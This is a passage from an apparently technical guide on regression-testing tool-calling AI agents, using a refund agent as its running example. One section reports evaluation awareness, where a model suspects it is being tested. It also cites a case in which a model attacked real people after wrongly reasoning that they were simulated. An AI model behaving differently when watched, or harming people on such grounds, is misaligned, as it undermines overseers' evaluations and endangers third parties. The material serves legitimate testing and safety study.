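The researchers then made 192 mutants, which are copies of the fixed tools with one small change each, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A test kills a mutant if it gives a different verdict on the mutant than on the correct code. Cut-point tests killed 51 mutants, and the comparison test killed none.

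The tests killed only 51 of 192 mutants, but none of the 141 survivors let the recorded unsafe action through. Of those survivors, 110 behaved the same as the correct code on everything the recorded input could reach, so no test built from these recordings could have killed them. The other 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. Of the 82 mutants that behaved differently on the recorded input, the tests killed 51, or 62%.

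The 110 unkillable mutants point to a weakness that a shop's test would share. If someone changed the $100 limit to $1,000, the tool would still refuse the $4,417 refund and the test would still pass, even though a mistaken $500 refund would go through. A recorded incident tests only one input, so the developer should add a few invented inputs near the limit, such as $100 and $101.

The study shows that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how many faults the method would catch in practice. The incidents were small, and the researchers wrote the faults, fixes and checks together. None had the loops and retries that make real agents hard to reproduce. The model was simulated and always gave the same output, so the 20 identical full replays are not evidence of how a hosted model would behave. With a real model running live after the cut point, results would vary between trials, and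 the test would need repeating like any other agent test. Chronicle also cannot yet record parallel tool calls or reproduce a recorded exception, so it cannot replay some of the most interesting incidents.

The overhead of recording and replay is unlikely to be an obstacle. Recording added about 23 microseconds per step, and 50 calls to a real model with recording were not detectably slower than 50 without it. A full replay of all six incidents took 3.5 milliseconds and made no model calls, so a team can run such tests after every code change.

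### Calls that nobody recorded

Replay works only if the recording contains a response to every call the new version makes. Suppose the refund agent's new prompt adds a check for the customer's earlier claims on similar items. The agent now calls `find_order` for an older order, 3902, but the recording has no response to that call. The team can fail the test, match the call loosely to a recorded one, simulate a response or let the call through to the live tool.

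Failing the test keeps invented data out of the result. In its mocked replay mode, NovaFabric stops with an error at any divergence unless the operator has chosen a more permissive setting. But an unrecorded call is not necessarily a regression, and in this example the new version is acting sensibly. The team should count such runs separately, because counting them as failures would make harmless changes in tool calls look like faults, and dropping them would mean judging the new version only on requests that it handled much like the old one.

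Loose matching ignores differences that should not affect the answer, such as a request number or a time stamp. It can also draw on more recordings. ZenML's *Build a regression suite from production* describes a frozen set of recorded runs, any of which can supply the answer to a call. ZenML advises widening the search this way only if the tool's answer does not depend on the conversation. The policy for damaged goods qualifies if all the recordings come from the same policy period, but the status of order 4417 does not, because a recording made after the refund would show the order as already refunded.

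Another option is to make up the tool's answer. ZenML lists four sources for a tool's answer during a replay: the recording, a fixed reply, the live tool and a language model. For a tool that changes something, its guide suggests a fixed reply when the new version sends different arguments from those recorded. The run can then continue, but its result rests partly on a made-up answer. Kitaru marks such answers in the log, and anyone investigating a surprising result should check for them first.

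During a replay, a live call returns a current answer, which may contradict answers recorded earlier. Live calls are also dangerous when the tool moves money. Kitaru currently sends calls to the live tools unless the user sets another policy, and ZenML warns that a replayed `refund_payment` call "refunds the card again". NovaFabric has a safer default. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, the operator must give separate permission for calls that read data, calls that change it and calls with outside effects. The software treats every call through the Model Context Protocol as having unknown effects, a category that requires its own permission. However, NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so code with unmarked calls should still run in a sandbox.

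The refund agent can use different remedies for different tools. The shop could match policy lookups loosely and send order lookups to a simulated order service that holds the same data as the recording. Calls to `issue_refund` should go to a simulated payment ledger and never to the live service.

### StableToolBench and later simulators

Researchers met the same problem when they built benchmarks on public web services. ToolBench, released in 2023, gave models tasks that together used thousands of services from an online marketplace. As services changed or went offline, scores from different months stopped being comparable. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by placing a virtual server between the model and the services. The server reuses stored responses, and when a call has no recording and its service no longer works, a language model simulates the response.

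Simulated answers are only as accurate as the information the model has about the service. For MirrorAPI, a 2025 successor, members of the same group trained a model on requests and responses from more than 7,000 real interfaces to make its answers resemble the real ones.

Software for building agents now includes similar simulators. IBM documents a tool engine that uses a language model to produce a plausible result from a tool's schema, with earlier calls in the session as examples. Developers can use it when the real infrastructure is unavailable, and IBM's software also has engines that make real calls. The *Tool Simulation* page in Amazon's Strands Agents documentation describes simulated tools that share state and a call history. A simulated `issue_refund` could therefore change what a simulated `find_order` returns later, which a store of separate responses can't do.

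Strands also checks each simulated answer against a schema. This ensures that a simulated `get_policy` returns a number of days, but the model could still return 60 when the shop's policy allows 30. For money, dates and permissions, a small program with a database works better because its rules are explicit and it gives the same answer every time. A language model is more useful for free text, such as a courier's description of a damaged parcel. Teams that use one should pin its version as well as the agent's, because an update to the simulator can look like a regression in the agent.

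### Recorded tool results with a new model

When a provider retires a model, recordings let a team try the replacement on real past requests without touching live systems. The recording supplies the tool results, and the new model runs live. In Kitaru, the user changes the model name and reruns the whole agent from the beginning. ZenML recommends doing this on a set of runs that combines recent traffic with past incidents. The set is frozen, and adding a run creates a new version, so nobody can mistake a change in the tasks for a change in the agent.

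*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that investigates database failures. In its example, the original agent traced lost connections to a server that had run out of memory. During the replay, the new model receives the same readings, and a report compares its conclusion at each step and its final diagnosis with the old model's. Vispute and Kadam plan a trial with 50 incidents and a changed prompt but report no results yet.

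Agreement with the old model is a weak measure of quality, since a new model that repeats the old model's wrong diagnosis would score perfectly. A person should therefore add the correct answer to each recorded case. ZenML advises storing this answer with the recording, where the grader can read it but the agent cannot.

Recordings also contain the effects of the old model's actions. Suppose the old refund agent looked up an order with `find_order`, issued a refund, and then called `find_order` again to confirm it. The recording of the second lookup shows the order as refunded. If the new model looks up the order twice *before* paying, the second lookup will show a refund that it never made. The new model may reasonably decide not to pay, and the grader will mark this as a failure. Recordings therefore suit agents that mostly read data, such as one that diagnoses faults. A refund agent needs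 tools that keep track of state as soon as the new model acts in a different order from the old one.

### Simulated customers

A recording contains what the customer said to the old agent. If the new version asks for a photo of the cracked kettle, the customer's next recorded message, "Yes, to my card please", doesn't answer that request. ZenML acknowledges that a replay can't produce what the user would have said next.

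One way around this is to test single turns. The test loads the recorded conversation up to a certain message, lets the new version take the next turn, and grades only that turn. This is cheap to run and uses only real customer messages, but it misses faults that build up over several turns, such as an agent that keeps asking for information it already has.

A second language model can play the customer in tests of whole conversations. The engineer gives it a goal and some facts, for example that the kettle arrived cracked, the order number is 4417 and the customer wants money rather than store credit. τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, pairs simulated customers with a working database and checks whether the database is in the expected state when the conversation ends. The simulated runs that Advani examined work in a similar way. The low share of false claims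 in telecom suggests that what the simulated customer can check may matter.

The simulated customer adds randomness and makes its own mistakes. It might reveal the order number before anyone asks, accept store credit when its instructions rule that out, or end the conversation early. A person should therefore read a sample of failed trials to see whether the agent or the customer went wrong. The shop should also instruct some simulated customers to be confused, impatient or dishonest, because a language model with a clear goal will probably explain its problem better than many real people do.

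### Simulators that are kinder than real services

Most simulated tools respond immediately, return tidy data and are never down for maintenance. An agent that passes every test against them may still fail when the real order service takes nine seconds to respond or returns two orders under one number. Testers can introduce such faults deliberately, a practice called fault injection, but they can only introduce the faults they know about.

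Some errors don't appear in a tool's definition. The two DBHub releases shared a definition but behaved differently, so a simulator built from it could match at most one of them. A simulator can also be too strict. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the real calendar ignored an outdated field name. If a simulated calendar had rejected it, the error message might well have prompted the agent to correct the name. The test would then have passed because the simulator reported an error that the real calendar didn't.

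The shop can look for such gaps by sending the same harmless requests to the stand-in and the real service every week and comparing the answers. This is easy with read-only tools. For payments, the shop can compare the simulated ledger with the payment company's test mode and occasionally issue a real refund of a few cents to its own card. For each difference it finds, it either corrects the simulator or adds a test case.

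Fixed replies and recordings take few enough resources to use on every code change. Simulated tools with state suit the full regression suite. Teams can reserve the sandbox for release candidates and any task whose result depends on the real service's validation rules.

### Models that suspect a test

Stand-ins may also affect results because the model notices them. In a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure, as does a Chinese news report on it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

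The 96% figure counts how often the model considered the possibility of a test, not how often it behaved differently, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure closer to behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. But cheema argues that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

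The figure doesn't carry over to a refund test either. A request to refund a cracked kettle looks much the same in a test and in production, and it offers no obvious incentive to misbehave. Many regressions would also occur whether or not the model identified its environment as a test. If a new tool description leads it to send an outdated field name, recognizing the test is unlikely to prevent the error.

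Signs that a scenario is a test matter more when the test measures restraint. Suppose a customer pressures the agent to split a $180 refund into two payments, each under the $100 limit. A model that detects these signs may refuse more firmly than it would with a real customer, so a perfect score on such tasks is weaker evidence than a perfect score on order lookups. If a new version detects tests more often than the old one, part of its apparent improvement may disappear in production.

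The effect can also go the other way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its test. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Likewise, a shop whose agent overpays in the sandbox should not dismiss the failure on the grounds that the agent "knew" the money wasn't real.

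Engineers can remove the most obvious signs of a test, such as customers named "Test User", orders numbered 12345 and prompts that mention a simulation. A frozen clock can also reveal a test if the provider inserts the real date into the same input. Recorded requests with consistent placeholders look more natural than invented ones. The shop can also measure the effect of such clues by running the same tasks with and without an obvious one, such as a line stating that all payments are simulated. If the pass rate changes, the agent's behaviour on those tasks depends on whether it recognises a test. If the rate stays the same, the result is somewhat reassuring, but the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

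## What a regression suite for tool calls checks

Stand-ins let the shop run its refund agent hundreds of times without paying anyone, but the shop still has to decide what each test should check. Zhang, Wang and Lei argue in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (2026) that an overall pass rate shows that an agent has got worse but not where. Engineers therefore divide a regression suite into layers, from tests of small parts, which take little time and compute, to tests of the whole agent, which take much more.

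| Layer | What runs | A fault it can find | When it runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contracts | The tools, without the agent | `issue_refund` now expects cents instead of dollars | Every change to a tool, and nightly for suppliers' tools | Seconds of computing time |
| Harness | The harness, with scripted model outputs | A refund above the limit goes through | Every code change | Milliseconds per case, no model calls |
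| Single decisions | The live model, for one reply | The model picks `issue_credit` for a customer who wants money | Every change to the prompt, model or tool definitions, and nightly | One model call per trial |
| Whole tasks | The complete agent in a test environment | The agent promises a refund and never issues it | Nightly and before each release | Several model calls per trial, plus those of a simulated customer |

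Kohl and colleagues apply the conventional "test automation pyramid" to agents, with many lightweight tests at the bottom and a few resource-intensive ones at the top.

### Tool contracts

A tool's contract covers its name, the arguments it accepts, and the form of its results and errors. A contract test calls the tool directly. For `issue_refund`, it sends a valid request and expects a refund number. It then sends a request without an order number, one with the amount as text and one with an unknown field, and expects a specific error each time. The last request catches tools that silently ignore unknown fields, as the calendar did with an outdated field name.

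Errors need their own tests because the model's next step depends on them. If the order service times out and `find_order` returns an empty list, the model may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. The contract should therefore require `find_order` to return one response when the service times out and a different one when it finds no matching order.

A test that uses a stand-in for a supplier's tool cannot detect changes to the real tool. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes integration tests that use real network calls to confirm that credentials work, schemas match and responses arrive quickly enough. The shop can run these tests nightly with harmless requests.

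### Scripted model outputs

The next layer tests the harness. A script replaces the model and sends the harness both correct and malformed outputs, so engineers can test how it handles outputs that a real model might produce only once in ten thousand runs.

| Scripted output | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| A call to `refund_order`, which does not exist | Run nothing and return an error that names the available tools |
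| `issue_refund` with the amount `"38,00"` | Reject the argument, and never read it as 3,800 |
| A tool call that breaks off halfway | Run nothing, ask the model again, and give up after a set number of attempts |
| Two identical `issue_refund` calls in one reply | Pay once |
| `issue_refund` for another customer's order | Refuse and log the attempt |
| `issue_refund` for $100.01 | Wait for human approval |
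| The same order lookup on every pass | Stop at the limit of 12 passes |

These tests run fast and give the same result every time. Zhang and colleagues built a suite of them for an ordering agent in commercial use. The suite runs on every change, and 225 of its cases ran in 2.39 seconds.

Good scripts take some preparation because a model's output passes through several parts of the harness, each of which expects certain fields and a certain history. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the tests of ten large open-source agents and looked closely at two of them. Kimi Code, a programming agent, has shared helper functions that build valid model replies, scripted fake models that play through whole exchanges, and local servers that imitate the model provider. Its tests run 93% of the harness lines that depend on model output. OpenClaw, a general-purpose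 agent, has many scripted replies too, but its developers have to build most of the surroundings anew for each test, and its tests run 57% of such lines. Two projects are too few to prove that the helpers caused the difference, but the explanation is plausible and helpers take little work to write.

### Live decisions and whole tasks

Tests with a scripted model can't show which tools the real model would call. The software company Red Hat gives the example of an updated agent that passes all its conventional tests but runs a web search whenever a user types "Hello". To catch this, the company's 2026 guide to behavioural testing recommends a file of queries, each with the tools the agent should call and some words the reply should contain. The entry for "Hello" has an empty list of tools.

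The suite can test a decision with one model call by loading a prepared conversation, requesting a reply and examining the tool call without running it. If `find_order` has just returned the order for the cracked kettle and the model has not yet seen the policy, `get_policy` is a good next call and `issue_refund` is not. Whole tasks need more model calls because the agent makes several passes. The shop makes 300 calls to test 60 single decisions five times each. Its 100 whole tasks, with five trials each and four passes per trial, need about 2,000, not counting calls for the simulated customer.

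Published advice differs on how often to run the live layers. Red Hat considers them too slow and expensive for every code change and runs them nightly. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, advise in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* against blocking a change because of a single noisy run and prefer to track pass rates over batches. Anthropic recommends running automated tests on each change to the agent and each model upgrade. It is reasonable to decide by the type of change. A new prompt or tool definition can alter any decision the model makes, so the live tests should run before it goes out. A change to the logging code rarely needs them. The nightly run is still necessary, because a model provider or supplier can change something without the shop's engineers touching any code.

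### What a test can assert

An assertion is a condition that must hold for a test to pass. Seven kinds cover most tool calls. One example uses another tool, `verify_identity`, which the shop adds for customers who email instead of signing in.

| Assertion | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Right tool | A customer who asks for money back gets a call to `issue_refund`, not `issue_credit` |
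| No tool | "Hello" leads to no tool call |
| Argument values and limits | The order is 4417, and the amount is $38.00 and no more than the price |
| Required order | `verify_identity` succeeds before any call to `issue_refund` |
| Forbidden call | A customer who asks for everyone's records triggers no lookup of other people's orders |
| Number of calls | The agent makes one refund request and at most eight tool calls in total |
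| Final state | The refund table has one new row, for order 4417 and $38.00, and nothing else has changed |

An assertion can be too weak if it checks too little. A test that the identity check comes before the payment must also look at the result of the check, because an agent that pays after a failed check has still made the two calls in the right sequence. A test of the final state must compare the whole database with its starting copy. If it only looks for the expected row, it will miss a second refund on another order.

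Other assertions can easily be too strict. An agent that repeats a refund request after a timeout may be following its instructions, provided the payment service recognises the duplicate. For such tasks, the shop should count the refunds in the ledger and set a separate, looser limit on requests.

When the harness blocks a forbidden tool call, the suite should record a pass for the harness and a failure for the model, which should not have requested the call. Red Hat recommends checking both the reply and the tool calls, because an agent can write that it is unable to do something and still call the tool.

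Assertions about the text of a reply are the least reliable. AWS lists exact string matching as a common mistake in testing agents. Red Hat instead checks whether the reply contains certain words, such as "return" and "days" for a question about the return policy. This allows for different wordings, but a reply with the wrong number of days would also pass, so the test should at least check for the correct number.

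The following pseudocode tests an email request for the kettle refund:

```
test "cracked kettle, request by email":
    passes = 0
    repeat 5 times:
        db = restore_snapshot("7 September")
        freeze_clock("7 September")
        run = agent.handle(
            sender  = "customer 204",
            message = "My kettle (order 4417) arrived cracked.
                       I'd like my money back.",
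            tools   = sandbox(db))

        ok = changes(db) == [new refund: order 4417, $38.00]
             and succeeded(run, "verify_identity")
                 before first_call(run, "issue_refund")
             and count(run.calls) <= 8
        if ok: passes = passes + 1
    report passes
```

The test reports how many of the five trials passed, and the shop sets the acceptable number separately. The code doesn't reference `get_policy`, so the test accepts an agent that has the policy in its prompt or one that reads it at any point before paying.

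### Grading the path or the outcome

Engineers disagree about how strictly a test should prescribe an agent's tool calls. Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author did not expect. A test that requires `find_order`, `get_policy` and `issue_refund` in that order fails an agent that reads the policy first. It also fails after a harmless improvement, such as adding a tool that returns the order and the policy together. Engineers who see many of these false alarms may stop trusting the suite.

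Huo and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. The refund table looks correct even if the refund agent skips the identity check for a customer who happens to be honest, or reads 200 strangers' orders before finding the right one. Developers often look at trajectories in monitoring software when they debug, but Huo and colleagues note that developers rarely turn what they find into automated tests.

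Some unsafe shortcuts will show up in the outcome if the shop adds a task designed to expose them. For example, an agent that skips the identity check will refund an impostor, so the shop can catch it with a task where an impostor asks for a refund and the correct outcome is no refund. But an agent that reads strangers' orders changes nothing in the database, so the shop can only catch it by checking its tool calls.

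Mullen and Gunderman suggest strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution and looser, outcome-based checks for complex ones. Complexity is a useful guide, but an identity check is required however complicated the request is. A better test is whether the shop would object if a human employee took the same steps and the customer still received the right amount. It would object to a skipped identity check but not to reading the policy before the order. Path assertions should cover only the steps the shop would insist on and leave the rest to the agent. Anthropic's example of a refund test similarly combines a check of the refund's final status with a required identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a limit of ten turns.

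Outcome checks can also reject good solutions. The flight task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole came from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Benchmarks in this family compare the final database with an expected one, so they reject a valid outcome that the task writer did not anticipate, just as a path check rejects an unexpected route. The shop can reduce this problem by testing for conditions instead of one exact result. For example, a test could accept either one combined refund or two separate ones for a customer with two damaged items.

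Engineers must also decide whether to give partial credit, which helps them see progress. Anthropic recommends it for tasks with several parts, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to pay is better than one that fails at once. In a regression suite, however, a weighted average could let a polite reply offset a wrong payment, so a trial should fail if any condition on money or identity is not met.

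### Code, model and human graders

A program can check most of the refund agent's conditions. Code graders are fast and cheap, and they give the same verdict on the same trial, but they can be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found an error in its own tests. The instructions for some tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

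A program can't easily judge whether a reply explains a refusal clearly or shows sympathy for a frustrated customer, so teams use a second language model with a written rubric. Anthropic recommends a separate model call for each quality, with the option to answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information. "Does the reply give the reason for the refusal, and does that reason match the policy the tool returned?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is the reply good?"

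Before the shop relies on a model grader, it has to compare the grader's verdicts with people's. Two employees first grade the same 100 replies without seeing each other's grades. Where they disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, so they rewrite it. They then agree on a final verdict for each reply and run the model grader on the same replies.

The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when most replies are good. If the employees accept 90 replies and reject 10, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and finds no bad reply. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

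κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that match, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side accepts a reply. For the grader that accepts everything, both are 0.90 and κ is 0. A grader that finds 8 of the 10 bad replies and wrongly rejects 5 good ones agrees only slightly more often, 93% of the time, but its κ is about 0.66. The shop should also report the two kinds of error separately, because a missed bad reply reaches a customer, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of an engineer's time.

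Ten bad replies are too few for a precise estimate, so the shop should deliberately collect more. It should also set aside some graded replies while it adjusts the rubric, and use them only for the final check. It should repeat the comparison whenever the model version or rubric changes. The video-editing company Descript, one of Anthropic's examples, moved from manual grading to model graders in this way. Its product team defines the criteria, and people check the graders periodically.

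Human graders remain the standard for judging other graders, but they are slow and expensive, and experts sometimes disagree. Their time is best spent checking model graders, settling disputed cases and reading transcripts. Anthropic's engineers do not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts behind it.

### How tasks enter the suite

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start for a suite, though teams often put off building one because they think it needs hundreds. Early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect, but a mature agent needs more and harder tasks. Bug reports, customer complaints and the checks developers already make by hand are good sources of tasks.

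To turn a complaint into a task, the shop removes the customer's personal details, rebuilds the order in the test database and writes down the correct outcome. Two people who know the refund policy should independently reach the same verdict on any trial. If they don't, the task will add noise to the results. The shop also needs a reference solution, a known correct run that passes every grader, to show that the task is solvable and the graders work. When a strong model fails a task every time over many trials, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task, not the model.

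Tasks can also come from a capability suite, which contains those the agent can't yet do reliably. A task involving an order that arrives in two parcels, one of them damaged, might start with a 30% pass rate and move to the regression suite once the agent handles it reliably. One good result isn't enough to justify the move, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes five trials in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A task moved on that basis may well fail the following week even though the agent hasn't changed. Requiring good results on several days avoids most of these false alarms.

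The suite also needs cases in which the agent should not act. If every test customer deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would score 100%. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude.ai assistant, using only questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. It revised both the prompt and the tests many times to balance searching too much against searching too little.

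Matched pairs of tasks work well for this. The two tasks are identical except that the kettle arrived six days ago in one and 45 days ago in the other. The agent has to pay in the first and refuse in the second. An agent that crashes or does nothing also leaves the refund table unchanged, so tasks that call for a refusal must check that the customer received one, with a correct reason. Other tasks should require the agent to ask a question before it pays, such as when a customer owns two kettles and doesn't mention which one broke.

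### How suites go stale

A test can become wrong without anyone editing it. If the shop shortens its refund window from 30 days to 14, every test that expects a refund for an order delivered 20 days ago is now wrong. Red Hat advises reviewing the expected tools and replies whenever a team adds tools, changes prompts or switches models, and it makes the agent's author responsible for them. It also recommends holding off on tests if an agent gets new tools every week, because they would go out of date too quickly to be worthwhile. Waiting makes more sense for tests of the model's decisions than for tests of payment limits, which the shop needs from the first day.

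When a refund test is outdated, the person who owns the refund policy should set the new expected outcome before anyone looks at the agent's result. Copying whatever the agent now does into the test would also record real regressions as expected behaviour.

A suite can also lose its value while its tests remain correct. If the shop starts selling furniture, the old tasks won't test how the agent handles a sofa too large for the courier to collect. Anthropic describes a different limit, saturation, in which an agent passes every solvable task. A saturated suite still detects regressions but no longer shows improvement. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short, single-attempt tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks.

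A suite can become less reliable as engineers tune the agent to it. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the rest of the suite checks for side effects. After enough rounds, the prompt may work better on the suite's tasks than on requests from the shop's customers. The shop should keep some tasks out of the loop and run them only before a release.

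### Metamorphic tests

Sometimes nobody knows the exact correct answer, but people can say how it should change when the input changes. A metamorphic test checks this relation between two runs. Computer scientists introduced the method in the 1990s for programs whose output is hard to verify. Huo and colleagues consider it a useful foundation for testing agents.

For the refund agent, some changes should make no difference:

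- The customer writes "my kettle is broken" instead of "the kettle arrived cracked".
- The customer has a different name.
- The message also mentions the weather.
- The harness lists the tools in a different order.

Other changes should have a definite effect. If the kettle costs $45 instead of $38, the refund should rise by $7. If it costs $120, the request should go to a person for approval.

One existing task can produce dozens of new ones this way, without anyone having to write an expected outcome for each. The shop should compare pass rates over several trials of each version of the task, because a single pair of runs may differ by chance. A metamorphic test can't detect a mistake that the agent makes in both runs. For example, an agent that refuses every refund would pass, because it treats all names and wordings the same.

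Property-based testing, a related method, generates many random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. It suits the harness layer, where each case takes almost no compute to run. A program can generate thousands of refund requests with odd amounts, repeated calls and foreign currencies, and check that total refunds for an order never exceed its price.

### Mutation tests

A suite may always pass because the agent is reliable or because the tests check very little. Engineers can find out which by running the suite on deliberately broken versions of the agent, called mutants. Chawla and Koul used mutants to assess their replay tests, and the method works equally well for a whole suite. For example, if someone deletes the ownership check from the harness and every test still passes, the suite needs a task involving another customer's order.

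For the harness and contract layers, standard software can create thousands of mutants and run the tests on each. Live tests are too expensive for that, so the shop can write a dozen mutants by hand. It might delete the prompt's line about the 30-day window, swap the descriptions of `issue_refund` and `issue_credit`, or make `issue_refund` report success without paying. A suite that misses any of these would probably miss the same fault if it happened by accident.

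Mutation tests have become more important because programming agents now write many tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classified 86,156 changes that these agents made to test files in 2,807 projects. Explicit checks were weak or missing in 80.2% of the changes. The share of new test files with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent. A test that calls `issue_refund` and checks nothing still counts towards coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. But it can detect only mutants that crash the program.

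### What developers test

Most published tests of agents concentrate on the parts that behave like conventional software. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. Developers put more than 70% of their testing effort into tools and workflows, and less than 5% into the part where the model plans and decides. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Developers rarely used methods designed for variable output, such as the DeepEval library, and mostly relied on familiar, less strict checks, for example whether a reply contains a certain word.

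Testing the predictable parts heavily makes sense because those tests take few resources to run and their failures are easy to interpret. The figure for prompts may also understate what developers do. Hasan and colleagues counted only test functions in Python files that follow a standard naming rule, so a team that keeps its live-model tests on a separate platform would seem to have none. Even so, a project that tests only the predictable parts would be unlikely to notice if a new prompt changed which tool the model picks.

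According to Huo and colleagues, *Tangent*, a 2026 study of open-source agents by Pan, Stennett and colleagues, found that only 7–8% of tests concern security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. Most of those are about security. There is no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, so developers rely on their own judgement of which edge cases matter. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 popular agent projects and found that tests rarely cover boundary values, hostile inputs or failures that span several tool calls.

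Xiong and colleagues measured how much of the harness existing tests run. They traced which lines depend on the model's output, directly or through other code. These lines made up 22% of the code on average but contained 32% of its branches, where a program chooses between paths. The tests ran an average of 44% of these lines, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% in Kimi Code. The tests detected 34% of the mutants (small, deliberate changes) in this code. Another 38% were in code that no test ran. About 26% went undetected even though a test ran the altered line, so better assertions might have caught some of them.

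In a random sample of 700 conditions that depend on model output, tests tried every result for half of those that enforce a policy, such as a permission rule, compared with 38% of those that handle tool calls and 18% of those that handle recovery from errors. Xiong and colleagues suggest that developers can see from a tool call's schema what to vary, whereas an error in the middle of a task depends on everything that happened before it. A shop that copies common practice will therefore tend to have the fewest tests for error recovery, such as what happens after a payment only partly succeeds.

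Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester to fill such gaps. It finds model-dependent lines that no test runs and prompts a language model to write tests that reach them. The prompt emphasizes that invented model replies must have the form that the rest of the harness expects. The model can also look up the definitions of classes and functions it needs. In two hours per project, the generated tests raised coverage of model-dependent lines by an average of 26 percentage points.

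The researchers then tried HarnessTester on 250 old bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. It received the location of each bug but no description. Its tests exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with 2 for the best existing test generators, but 7 of its 50 apparent detections were false alarms. In one of those, the test left out a required field and expected the harness to handle the omission in a way that nobody had specified.

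On recent versions of the agents, the generated tests found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new bugs by the time Xiong and colleagues finished the paper. The model calls cost about $82, or 67 cents per bug, but people also had to inspect every failing test.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It is supposed to replace passwords and other secrets with placeholders when it saves the history of a run. The code did this for plain text and text in a list, but not for text in a list inside another list, so a secret in a table of values ended up in the saved file. The generated test put a fake credential in such a table, saved the history and searched the file for it. The shop can run the same test on the software that records its own agent's runs.

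## Deciding whether a new version is worse

A new version of the refund agent promises to refund the cracked kettle but never issues the payment, while the old version handled the same task correctly. Either the new version has a fault, or both versions may fail this task once in twenty trials and the old one happened to succeed. The shop therefore has to compare the two versions' success rates, which it can only estimate from a limited number of trials.

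### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate on a task is the probability *p* that a single trial passes. Two related measures describe several trials of the same task. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in all of three trials, which is its pass^3, and a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one, which is its pass@3. The pass@k measure suits an agent whose attempts can be checked before one is used, such as a coding agent whose code can be run against existing tests. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

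Raising an average success rate to the power *k* underestimates pass^k when some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and passes the rest half of the time averages 75%, but its average pass^3 is 56%, not 42% (0.75^3). Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger gap for Devstral-2, a programming model that evidently solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Its average success rate per attempt was 63.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been 10% and its pass@5 would have been 99%, but they were 49.1% and 76.2%.

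*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, reports an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of tasks. This means it either passed all three trials of a task or failed all three. An engineer can reproduce failures like these with very few trials.

To estimate pass^k, a team runs *n* trials of a task, counts the *c* successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes:

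pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The team then averages the result over all tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the trials are interchangeable, so earlier attempts must leave nothing behind for later ones.

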